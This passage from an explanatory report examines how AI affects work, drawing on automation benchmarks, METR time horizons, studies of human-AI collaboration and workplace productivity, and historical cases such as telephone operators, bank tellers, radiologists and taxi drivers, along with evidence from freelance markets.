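The same reasoning implies that automation could come suddenly. A model that improves from 65% to 95% might still leave an employee something to fix in every task, and a slightly better one might leave her nothing to fix. This has already happened to one of Epoch's tasks, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got the charts right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

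Later models still fall short on the remaining work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The sample was small, with eleven tasks at one research organisation, and the organisation's own staff judged the results. But they know what the work is for, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

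### Long tasks and small errors

METR, a research organisation that also assesses the risk of losing control of AI, measures progress by the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

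A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only about 27 minutes at 80%. An employer who can tolerate one failure in five would therefore have to give the model tasks less than a tenth as long as an employer who can tolerate failure half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models had reached about that length by then, so precise figures for newer models deserve little trust.

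Longer tasks might be harder partly because errors compound. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing it correctly is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

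An AI system can therefore be very reliable at each step and still be useless for a long piece of work. But the table also shows how quickly this can change. If every freelance project had 50 steps, raising reliability from 96.6% to 98.2% per step would lift the automation rate from 17.9% to 41.3%, the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. That means making about half as many mistakes, which is a big improvement but doesn't imply a new kind of intelligence.

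A single mistake is less likely to ruin real work than this suggests, because workers notice and correct mistakes, and AI agents increasingly do too. If a second agent catches half the errors in the 20-step example, the chance of success rises from 67% to about 82%. Mistakes also tend to occur together. For example, a model that cannot read a floor plan will probably get every room wrong.

The Remote Labor Index gives a more serious reason to doubt that compounding errors explain most failures there. If errors accumulated steadily, AI should fail more often on projects that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or even rise slightly with the time the freelancer needed. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a professional, but AI still couldn't do it in July, whereas it could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person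 hours. Lacking one particular skill may matter more in such work than the number of steps. This also means that nobody can use a time horizon measured on software to predict which freelance projects AI will be able to do.

### The parts of a job that the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham mainly object that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents are self-contained, meaning that someone has already worked out what the client wants and written it down. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the project also supplied the brief, and reviewers checked that it contained everything necessary. An employee often has to find out what is wanted by asking colleagues, remembering what the boss disliked last time, or showing someone a rough version. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly on these tests to change jobs more than it replaces them, with people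 spending more time delegating work to AI and checking it, as many programmers already do.

In February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, Brand and Burnham thought it reasonable to expect that index to take the longest of the three to reach its ceiling. Nine months later, a model reportedly completed 41.3% of the index's freelance projects, so the earlier low scores are now much less reassuring. But the faster rise doesn't answer their objection, which is about what a high score would mean. Epoch's own tasks are better evidence on this point because they require more context, and the same model still did not meet the standard there.

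The objection is much weaker for freelancers than for employees because, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, freelance projects come with less context. Someone who sells logos on a platform often gets little more than a paragraph of instructions and a few files, which is close to what the AI gets in the test.

Freelancers also find clients, agree on a price, ask what a vague brief means, and revise the work when the client changes his mind, none of which automation rates measure. AI has not shown that it can do these tasks, but that may not protect freelancers, because some of the tasks exist only when the client is hiring a person. A shop owner who makes a logo with an AI subscription doesn't need anyone to find him or negotiate with him, and he can ask for a tenth revision without feeling rude. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services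 is already shifting as AI use grows.

A client who hires an architect to draw a floor plan pays partly for someone who will notice a wrong measurement and be liable if she misses it. If he uses AI instead, he probably has to do the checking and take on the liability himself. This hardly matters for a logo, because he can see whether he likes it. But a wrong measurement in a floor plan might go unnoticed until the builder arrives, so he may still want to pay an architect even if the AI's plans are usually as good as hers.

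## Studies of people working with AI

An architect who checks an AI's floor plans is worth paying only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. She might fail to do so once the AI is better than she is, and then her client pays more for worse plans. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI. Many measure how much more people produce with its help, but an employer can use higher output per worker either to sell more or to employ fewer people.

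### Does the person still add anything?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Most of the tasks were decisions, and the person nearly always made the final decision. The paper reports its results in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

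On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). People gained more from the AI's help on tasks where the AI was better, though on those tasks the AI did better still without them.

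In one experiment, people working alone correctly judged whether a hotel review was fake 55% of the time. The AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answer were right 69% of the time. For every 100 reviews, the people who saw its answer must have overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People working with the AI therefore corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. If so, a person who once improved the AI's results can start to make them worse as the AI improves, even if she is as good at her job as ever.

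An employer might still keep a worker because the law requires a human decision or because someone has to answer for mistakes. The experiments don't measure either factor. Many participants were students or people recruited online, who probably had less to add than experienced professionals.

Results were more promising for tasks that involve creating something, such as a text or an image. Human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (0.19), though chance could explain the difference. Most of the AI studied was of an older kind that classifies or predicts.

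In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They again found that pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner, by 0.35. In the newer experiments, giving people and AI separate parts of a task went with better results. Only three of the older experiments had divided the work this way, too few to show a clear benefit. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the data may be wrong.

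Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

People may know things that an AI doesn't and still barely improve its answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested an AI model that was right on 68.9% of questions. People were right on a further 8.9%, where the model was wrong, so a perfect division of the questions between them would have scored 77.8%. The actual combination scored 69.3%. The system used the model's confidence to decide when to ask a person, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

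*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related limit mathematically. In its model, a person and an AI working together can do better than either alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to do better without her. The range of AI ability between these two points narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with hers.

### The call centre

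*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of generative AI in a real workplace, covers a job much like that of the clerks in the earlier examples. It uses data on 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, their company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. The tool suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

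Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so agents got the tool at different times, which economists call a staggered rollout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's output with the change among agents who did not have the tool. This method is weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who got the tool, and the agents they chose were already better than those who never got it. A simpler comparison that ignores such differences between agents would have put the gain at 24%.

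With these differences controlled for, the tool raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to about 2.27. The least skilled and least experienced agents resolved about 30% more. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a first version of the paper in 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gains at 14% on average and 34% for novices.

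Novices probably gained most because the tool passed on some of what the best agents knew. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. An agent with two months' experience and the tool did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no tool. Some of the gain came from learning, since agents still did better than they had before getting the tool when a technical fault cut off its suggestions.

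This could help novices or make them less necessary. If a newcomer is fully useful after two months, hiring one is less risky, and the firm may prefer her to a more expensive veteran. But if every agent resolves 15% more problems and customers don't bring more of them, the firm needs 13% fewer agents, and it can cut that many by not hiring newcomers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60% of call-centre agents leave each year, so a hiring freeze could do this in less than three months. A later system trained on the best agents' chats might also answer customers directly, in place of novices. The study doesn't show which of these happens because its data do not include wages or hiring.

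A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba largely confirms the pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied support agents who handle several short chats at once, mostly about refunds, returns and deliveries. Alibaba gave some randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

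As in the call centre, weaker agents gained most. But the top fifth of agents got worse, and their customers gave lower ratings and returned more often. These agents used the assistant less than others, so blind trust in it probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents switch between chats. A chatbot had already reduced the agents' job, because customers talk to it first and reach a person only if it fails.

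Novices don't gain the most from AI in every job. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an overview from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant gave business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs. The less skilled entrepreneurs had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without the assistant, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their business. An entrepreneur may not find out for months that a suggestion was bad, while a support agent can often tell within minutes.

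### How much of the extra code reaches users

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were submitting 44 pull requests a month each, up from 21 in early 2025.

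AI probably caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI had raised a developer's output by about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects since adoption of only 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first started using AI and grew over the following months, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of it.

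The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that the company could do without some of the human review. But the share of changes reversed is weak evidence of quality, because some faults take longer to appear and developers may patch a fault without reversing the change.

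Merged code is also not yet a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra work further, with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. These are their estimates for a developer who uses autocomplete, agents that work alongside her and agents that work unattended:

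| Kind of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that a version is ready, and AI has sped up these steps much less than writing code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak links described earlier, and estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this human effort. The gap between growth in lines of code and growth in releases may also be partly an artefact, because AI can use many more lines than a person would for the same change.

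The results at the software company are consistent with this. The company's target counted pull requests, which come in the middle of the process, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. Neither count measures how much additional useful software reached customers.

The gap could narrow if firms find that they can safely skip human review. Some open-source projects already seem to do little of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people write with AI in these projects are closed without an explicit review. But if skipping review lets through faults that take a year to surface, today's figures overstate the gain.

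Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, which included Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or users may not have found them yet. If cheaper software really doesn't attract more use, the demand elasticity is low, and higher output per developer is more likely to cost jobs. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, for which demand could be quite different.

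Studies of software developers also give less support to the idea that AI mainly helps novices. At the company with the doubling target, junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised output by only 3.6%. According to He and colleagues, the gains in that study went mostly to experienced developers. Programmers have to recognise when code that looks right is wrong, which beginners may not be able to do.

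### From output to the number of workers

Most of these studies could not have detected a loss of jobs even if there had been one. In a trial like Alibaba's, agents with the assistant and agents without it work for the same employer. If the employer hires fewer people because of the assistant, the comparison between the two groups doesn't show it. To measure the effect on jobs, researchers would have to compare whole firms, but firms that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways besides AI.

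The software company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per active developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. The company may have been growing anyway, and some of the additional people may have been managers who used to write little code, so this isn't evidence that AI created jobs. But higher output per developer did not quickly lead to fewer developers there.

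SIEPR also describes a large Danish study of workers' use of AI and their employment. It found that workers' tasks and use of time had changed, but their employment, hours and earnings had not. Employment among young software developers in the United States has fallen since late 2022, but experiments that measure workers' output cannot show whether AI is the reason.

The call-centre result is also a limited guide to jobs today because the tool from 2020 could only suggest replies, so the company needed an agent for every chat. Some companies now let AI answer customers directly, and the number of agents they need depends more on how many chats reach an agent than on how fast each agent works. If AI resolves half the chats alone and agents work no faster, the company needs half as many agents. It would need more than half if the remaining chats are the long and difficult ones, which seems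 likely.

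## Occupations where machines overtook people at a central task

Trials of today's AI tools end too early to show what happens to an occupation once a machine is better than people at its main task. But this has already happened in several occupations, in some cases long enough ago that researchers know what became of the workers. The five cases below are famous, not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how common each outcome is.

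### Telephone operators

In 1920 most American callers had to tell an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of employed young, white, American-born women did this work. Manual switching suited small networks better than large ones, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. With a dial telephone and a mechanical switch, callers could connect local calls themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the network, expected the switches to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

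The change to automatic switching was slow across the country but sudden in each city. Inventors had a working automatic switch in the early 1890s, but AT&T did not recommend it until 1917, when the technology had improved and operators had become more expensive. Of the company's telephones, 32% had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and it converted the last ones in 1978. In a single city, engineers prepared for two or three years and then moved the wires in a few minutes.

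Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used these sudden changes to measure the effect on workers. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which the comparison adjusts for, but some of the timing was arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939.

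In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Most women changed their names at marriage and are hard to trace between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who already had the job. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from cities that had not, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women from switching cities who still worked were in occupations that paid roughly 5% less than those of women from the other cities.

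The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them after a period of unemployment and for lower pay. The other 27 apparently had no job.

Younger women did much better. Those who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women before it, although the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. Of every 1,000 young women with jobs, about 15 fewer were operators, 5 more were typists or secretaries, and 8 more were waitresses. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers find new uses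 for workers who become available. Cities that depended on manufacturing or switched during the Great Depression adjusted less well.

National figures for operators at telephone companies give a different impression from those for single cities. The numbers below are calculated from the census percentages and rounded.

| Year | Young, white, American-born women | All other operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
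| 1910 | 52,000 | 21,000 | 73,000 |
| 1920 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 135,000 |
| 1930 | 108,000 | 74,000 | 182,000 |
| 1940 | 42,000 | 110,000 | 153,000 |

In the 1920s the network grew so fast that the number of operators rose by a third, even though a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by the end of the decade. The total in 1930 therefore gave little sign that the switches threatened operators' jobs. In the 1930s the total fell by 16%, but the number of young women in the job fell by about 60%. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed an operator, and this harder work went to experienced women. The Depression probably contributed, since firms hire few beginners in a slump. An occupation can therefore shut out many beginners while its total employment changes much less.

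The good result for younger women may not carry over to AI. No machine in 1930 could write a letter, so a girl who could not become an operator could learn to type. AI that answers customers' questions can also draft letters and keep records, so the jobs most like the lost ones may shrink at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross are less worried, pointing out that local economies adjusted even though mechanical switches replaced operators more directly and abruptly than most technology replaces workers today.

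### Bank tellers

A cash machine can hand out money at any hour and costs less than a teller. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to figures from the economist James Bessen reproduced in Econlife (2015).

Bessen's explanation, quoted in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, is that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. With 13 tellers per branch, banks needed 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Bessen says banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation, so cash machines alone might well have reduced the number of tellers. Total employment in the United States also grew by more than a quarter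 in those years, so tellers' share of all jobs fell.

The growth didn't last, and by 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000 tellers. Cash machines make branches cheaper to run, but banks have been closing them anyway. The University of Michigan attributes the closures largely to digital banking, such as depositing a cheque by phone, which gives customers less reason to visit a branch.

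The number of bank tellers eventually fell, though it took decades after cash machines arrived. People who cite tellers to show that AI won't cost jobs usually end their account in about 2002, before the decline. AI that suggests replies to support agents resembles the cash machine, while AI that customers use directly is more like the banking app.

### Chess players

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A chess program on an ordinary phone can now beat any person alive. Professionals quickly adopted the programs and now use them to prepare for almost every serious game. People still play chess professionally, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Official employment statistics don't count chess players separately, so it is hard to say how their number has changed.

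The profession survived because spectators and sponsors pay for a contest between people rather than for good moves. Organisers treat help from a computer as cheating. Amateurs who take lessons may also want a teacher they can talk to. Stronger machines don't reduce this demand, and they may even increase it by letting viewers see at once who is winning.

Very little other work is like this. People still pay to watch sprinters, although cars are much faster, but they don't hire sprinters to deliver parcels. A shop owner who needs a logo probably doesn't care who drew it. Even in chess, people who want only the output use the machine. A newspaper, for example, no longer has to ask a grandmaster whether a sacrifice was sound.

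The comparison with chess works better for actors, athletes, priests and perhaps some therapists, whose customers may value having a human do the work. Some buyers of art and craft do too. But an accountant's clients mostly want correct accounts, so the comparison offers accountants little reassurance.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

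Hinton was partly right about what the machines could do. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that around three quarters are for radiology. Some of these radiology devices read certain images at least as well as trained radiologists do.

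Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk rating, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

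The final results cover cancers found between screenings, which are often more dangerous. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure. It met that aim but didn't prove that AI support was better. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't show how well AI would do alone.

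If radiologists did nothing except read mammograms, a 44% cut in reading would threaten many of their jobs. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and cheaper reading doesn't increase the number of women that age, so the elasticity of demand is probably close to zero. But breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden, so the time they save can go to patients who would otherwise wait.

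The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. This was only slightly faster than population growth, and it is weak evidence of demand because the number of radiologists depends heavily on how many doctors hospitals trained years earlier. Pay and vacancies are more informative. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The postings come from a recruitment company, which may count some jobs twice, but pay would be unlikely to rise 9% in a declining profession.

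Hinton now says his prediction was "way early", according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026). In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he gave two reasons for the mistake. Cheaper readings led to more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

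His account of demand may overstate AI's role. American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but the population was also ageing, and more people had obtained health insurance in the previous decade. More scans also require more people to operate the machines. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026), who runs workforce programmes at a San Francisco hospital system, cites an estimate that the Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have.

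A legal rule also protects American radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose this income, however accurate the AI was. This makes it hard to tell how many radiologists hospitals would employ without the rule. Radiologists' continued employment is good evidence against the timing Hinton predicted, but weaker evidence that the work needs a person.

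### Taxi drivers

Driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's job. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven about 271 million miles in five US areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Its figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes instead of 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435.

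Waymo made this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. Its benchmark is the average driver, who may be worse than an experienced taxi driver. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but even if the true rate were three times as high, it would still be far below the human rate.

Adoption was slow for years but is now fast. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and its taxis added about 50 million in the next three months.

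When demand falls, drivers for companies such as Uber wait longer between trips and earn less, and some eventually quit, but they are rarely dismissed. Gridwise (2026), which collects data from drivers, compared five cities that have driverless taxis to the country as a whole from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in the five cities as nationally. Hourly pay fell in three of the cities but rose nationally. In an earlier Gridwise comparison, reported by The Rideshare Guy, hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% over a year in four cities with driverless taxis and rose by 1.0% in markets without them.

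This is consistent with driverless taxis taking customers from human drivers, but other explanations are possible. Waymo chose these cities, and they differ from the rest of the country in many ways. Gridwise acknowledges in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it cannot separate the effect of the taxis from other changes in each market. For example, bonuses per trip rose by 186% in the five cities over two years, compared with 41% nationally. Ride-hailing companies may be paying more to keep their drivers, or competing harder with each other. None of these figures show how many drivers have quit.

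The effect could become much larger. Quartz cites a projection by S&P Global that driverless cars will provide about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers by around 2041. S&P also expects their rides to cost over 60% less than the current $3.25 a mile, or under $1.30. Cheaper rides would probably lead people to take more, as cheaper branches led banks to open more, but the extra driverless trips wouldn't employ drivers the way new branches employed tellers.

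Driverless taxis may not replace all drivers soon, partly because drivers do more than drive. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) describes research on these other tasks. A passenger in a wheelchair, for instance, may need help getting in. But a company could hire a few attendants for such passengers and carry everyone else without staff.

### Robots and forty years of lost jobs

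Two broader studies don't rely on famous cases. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots, which weld, paint and move parts in factories. Robots spread much faster in some industries than in others, so they compared local areas of the United States from 1990 onwards by how exposed their industries were. An area with many car factories, for example, was more exposed than one with many offices. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of adults work, that is about three jobs lost per robot.

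The estimate covers the area's whole workforce, not just people who did the robots' tasks. It includes jobs lost in local shops when factory workers have less to spend, and jobs that displaced workers found elsewhere in the area. This makes it a useful check on the hopeful result for young women in the telephone study, because new jobs may appear after automation and still not make up for the lost ones. However, the effect depends on the machines and the period. Factories were also losing jobs to Chinese imports, and Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to separate those losses from the effect of robots. AI may also raise output by more or less than robots did.

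Economists at Goldman Sachs instead studied people in the United States who lost jobs to technology after 1979. They found these people took longer to find work than other displaced workers and earned less afterwards. Goldman has also studied people displaced since 2025, but it is too early to know their long-term earnings. The older results agree with the telephone study, in which the harm fell mainly on people who already had the job. A healthy employment rate years later would not make up for their losses.

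### Why the outcomes differed

Demand preserved bank tellers' jobs for a time, but only because the extra branches still needed tellers. Hospitals also still need radiologists, because radiologists do other tasks and American insurers require a physician. A driverless taxi company may need people for very few tasks, and a telephone company with mechanical switches needed nobody to connect a local call.

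The legal protection could weaken without any improvement in AI, because a government that wants shorter waiting lists or lower costs can change a payment rule. Telephone operators had no similar rule to protect them, and the public had to accept dialling because AT&T removed the switchboards. Many office workers also lack such protection, since no law requires a company to have a person answer an email about a late parcel.

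The speed of adoption matters because people leave jobs anyway, so a slow change requires fewer dismissals. AT&T's operators left at rates of up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose half its operators in about 16 months without dismissing anyone, less time than engineers needed to prepare the changeover. Even so, many women who wanted to stay lost their careers. Radiologists train for many years and rarely change profession, so a sudden fall in demand would be much harder on them. A student who chooses radiology in 2026 also has to guess what AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

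AI could spread faster than most of these machines. AT&T had to install switches in every exchange, and Waymo has to buy cars and get permission to operate in each city. A firm that already uses AI to draft emails may be able to let it send them by changing a setting. Large companies would take longer because of integration and legal checks, but they wouldn't need to install new equipment.

Clerks who answer customers' emails are more like telephone operators than radiologists, because customers who want a refund don't much care who arranges it. The difficult cases would probably go to experienced clerks, as long-distance calls went to experienced operators. Young people who might have become clerks would have to look for other work, and their prospects would depend on how many similar occupations AI had also affected.

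## Freelance markets

If clients can use AI instead of people, the effect should appear in freelance markets earlier than in ordinary employment. On online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients hire people for single jobs, often at a fixed price and without meeting them. When a job ends, the client can stop ordering work without giving notice or severance pay, while an employer who needs fewer staff has to dismiss some of them or wait for them to leave.

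The marketplaces also record the date, price and type of every job, so researchers can measure a fall in demand within months. An individual freelancer may find the fall much harder to notice, because her orders were always irregular and she never hears about jobs that clients decide not to post.

### The first studies after ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups of researchers looked for its effect on freelance work. Demand might have changed even without ChatGPT, so they compared types of work it could do with types it couldn't, before and after the release. This method is known as difference-in-differences.

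Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs a week before ChatGPT and 750 afterwards, while posts for work that AI can't do fell from 1,000 to 950. Researchers using this method assume that writing posts would also have fallen to 950 without ChatGPT. The actual number is 21% lower, and they attribute that gap to AI.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. They also found that posts for image creation fell by 17% after the release of AI image generators. The fall for writing alone was about 30%, the steepest of any category, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Using Google search data, Demirci and colleagues found that demand fell more where the public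 seemed more aware that ChatGPT could do the work.

The comparison could mislead if AI also affected demand for the other types of work. For example, a client who no longer pays for articles might spend the money on videos. Demand for video editors would then rise, and the gap between writing and video editing would be larger than the number of writing jobs lost. The gap would also be wrong if demand for writing was already falling for other reasons.

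Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the same method on Upwork but followed individual freelancers. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their Brookings article on the study, puts the effect on freelancers in exposed occupations at about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings. They found similar effects after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released in 2022. A good record didn't protect freelancers, and the best ones may have lost more.

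The studies that found a 2% fall in contracts and a 21% fall in posts measured different things. Many posts never lead to a contract, and a writer who loses one type of job can take another. The studies also covered different groups of workers and periods. The 2% figure is probably the better guide to what happened to established freelancers in the first months, and the 21% figure to the change in how many jobs clients advertised.

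Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, grouped job posts by the skills they required and used a language model to judge which groups AI could replace. About 10% of posts were in replaceable groups. Demand for these skills fell by up to 50% in short jobs. Demand fell for translation, copywriting and simple programming, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. Meanwhile, demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

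Total demand for freelancers did not fall, but the total is a poor measure of what happened to people whose work AI could do. If their work makes up a tenth of all job posts and those posts fall by half, the total falls by only 5%, which modest growth elsewhere can offset. Demand for beginners fell even in the types of work that AI made more valuable.

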